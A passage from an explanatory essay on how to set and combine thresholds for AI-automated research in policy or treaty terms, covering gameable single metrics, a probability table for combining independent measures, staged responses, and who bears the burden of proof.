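A single-number threshold, such as "Claude leads 50% of the work," is easier for companies to agree on in a treaty and harder to dispute afterwards. But every such number is biased in its own way, and a company under pressure could lower its number without changing how the research gets done, either by counting tasks differently or by having managers require one human approval per task.

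Several conditions are harder to manipulate, but the rule for combining them matters a great deal. Suppose there are three independent measures. Each has an 80% chance of registering a real crossing, and a 10% chance of registering one that hasn't happened:

| Rule | Chance of catching a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure is enough | 99% | 27% |
| At least two must agree | 90% | 3% |
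| All three must agree | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring every condition at once would miss about half of real crossings. The two-out-of-three rule looks best, but only if the measures fail independently. Three measures that all use Claude to read the same company's logs could easily be wrong together. A better set would combine different sources, such as a rerun of research without human help, an estimate of the pace of progress from public tests, and an outsider's count of human hours.

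The response can also come in stages. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and have less demanding consequences. Crossing a threshold on any one measure could then bring in outside evaluators immediately, while a pause could follow if two independent measures showed a crossing, so a false alarm on one measure would lead only to an investigation.

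Somebody also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. On automated research, Anthropic has continued as long as it believes it hasn't reached a doubling. On cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in August that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training. Under OpenAI's standard, uncertainty is a reason to act. Current attribution methods are so imprecise that the choice between these two standards could easily matter more than whether the threshold is 2 or 5.
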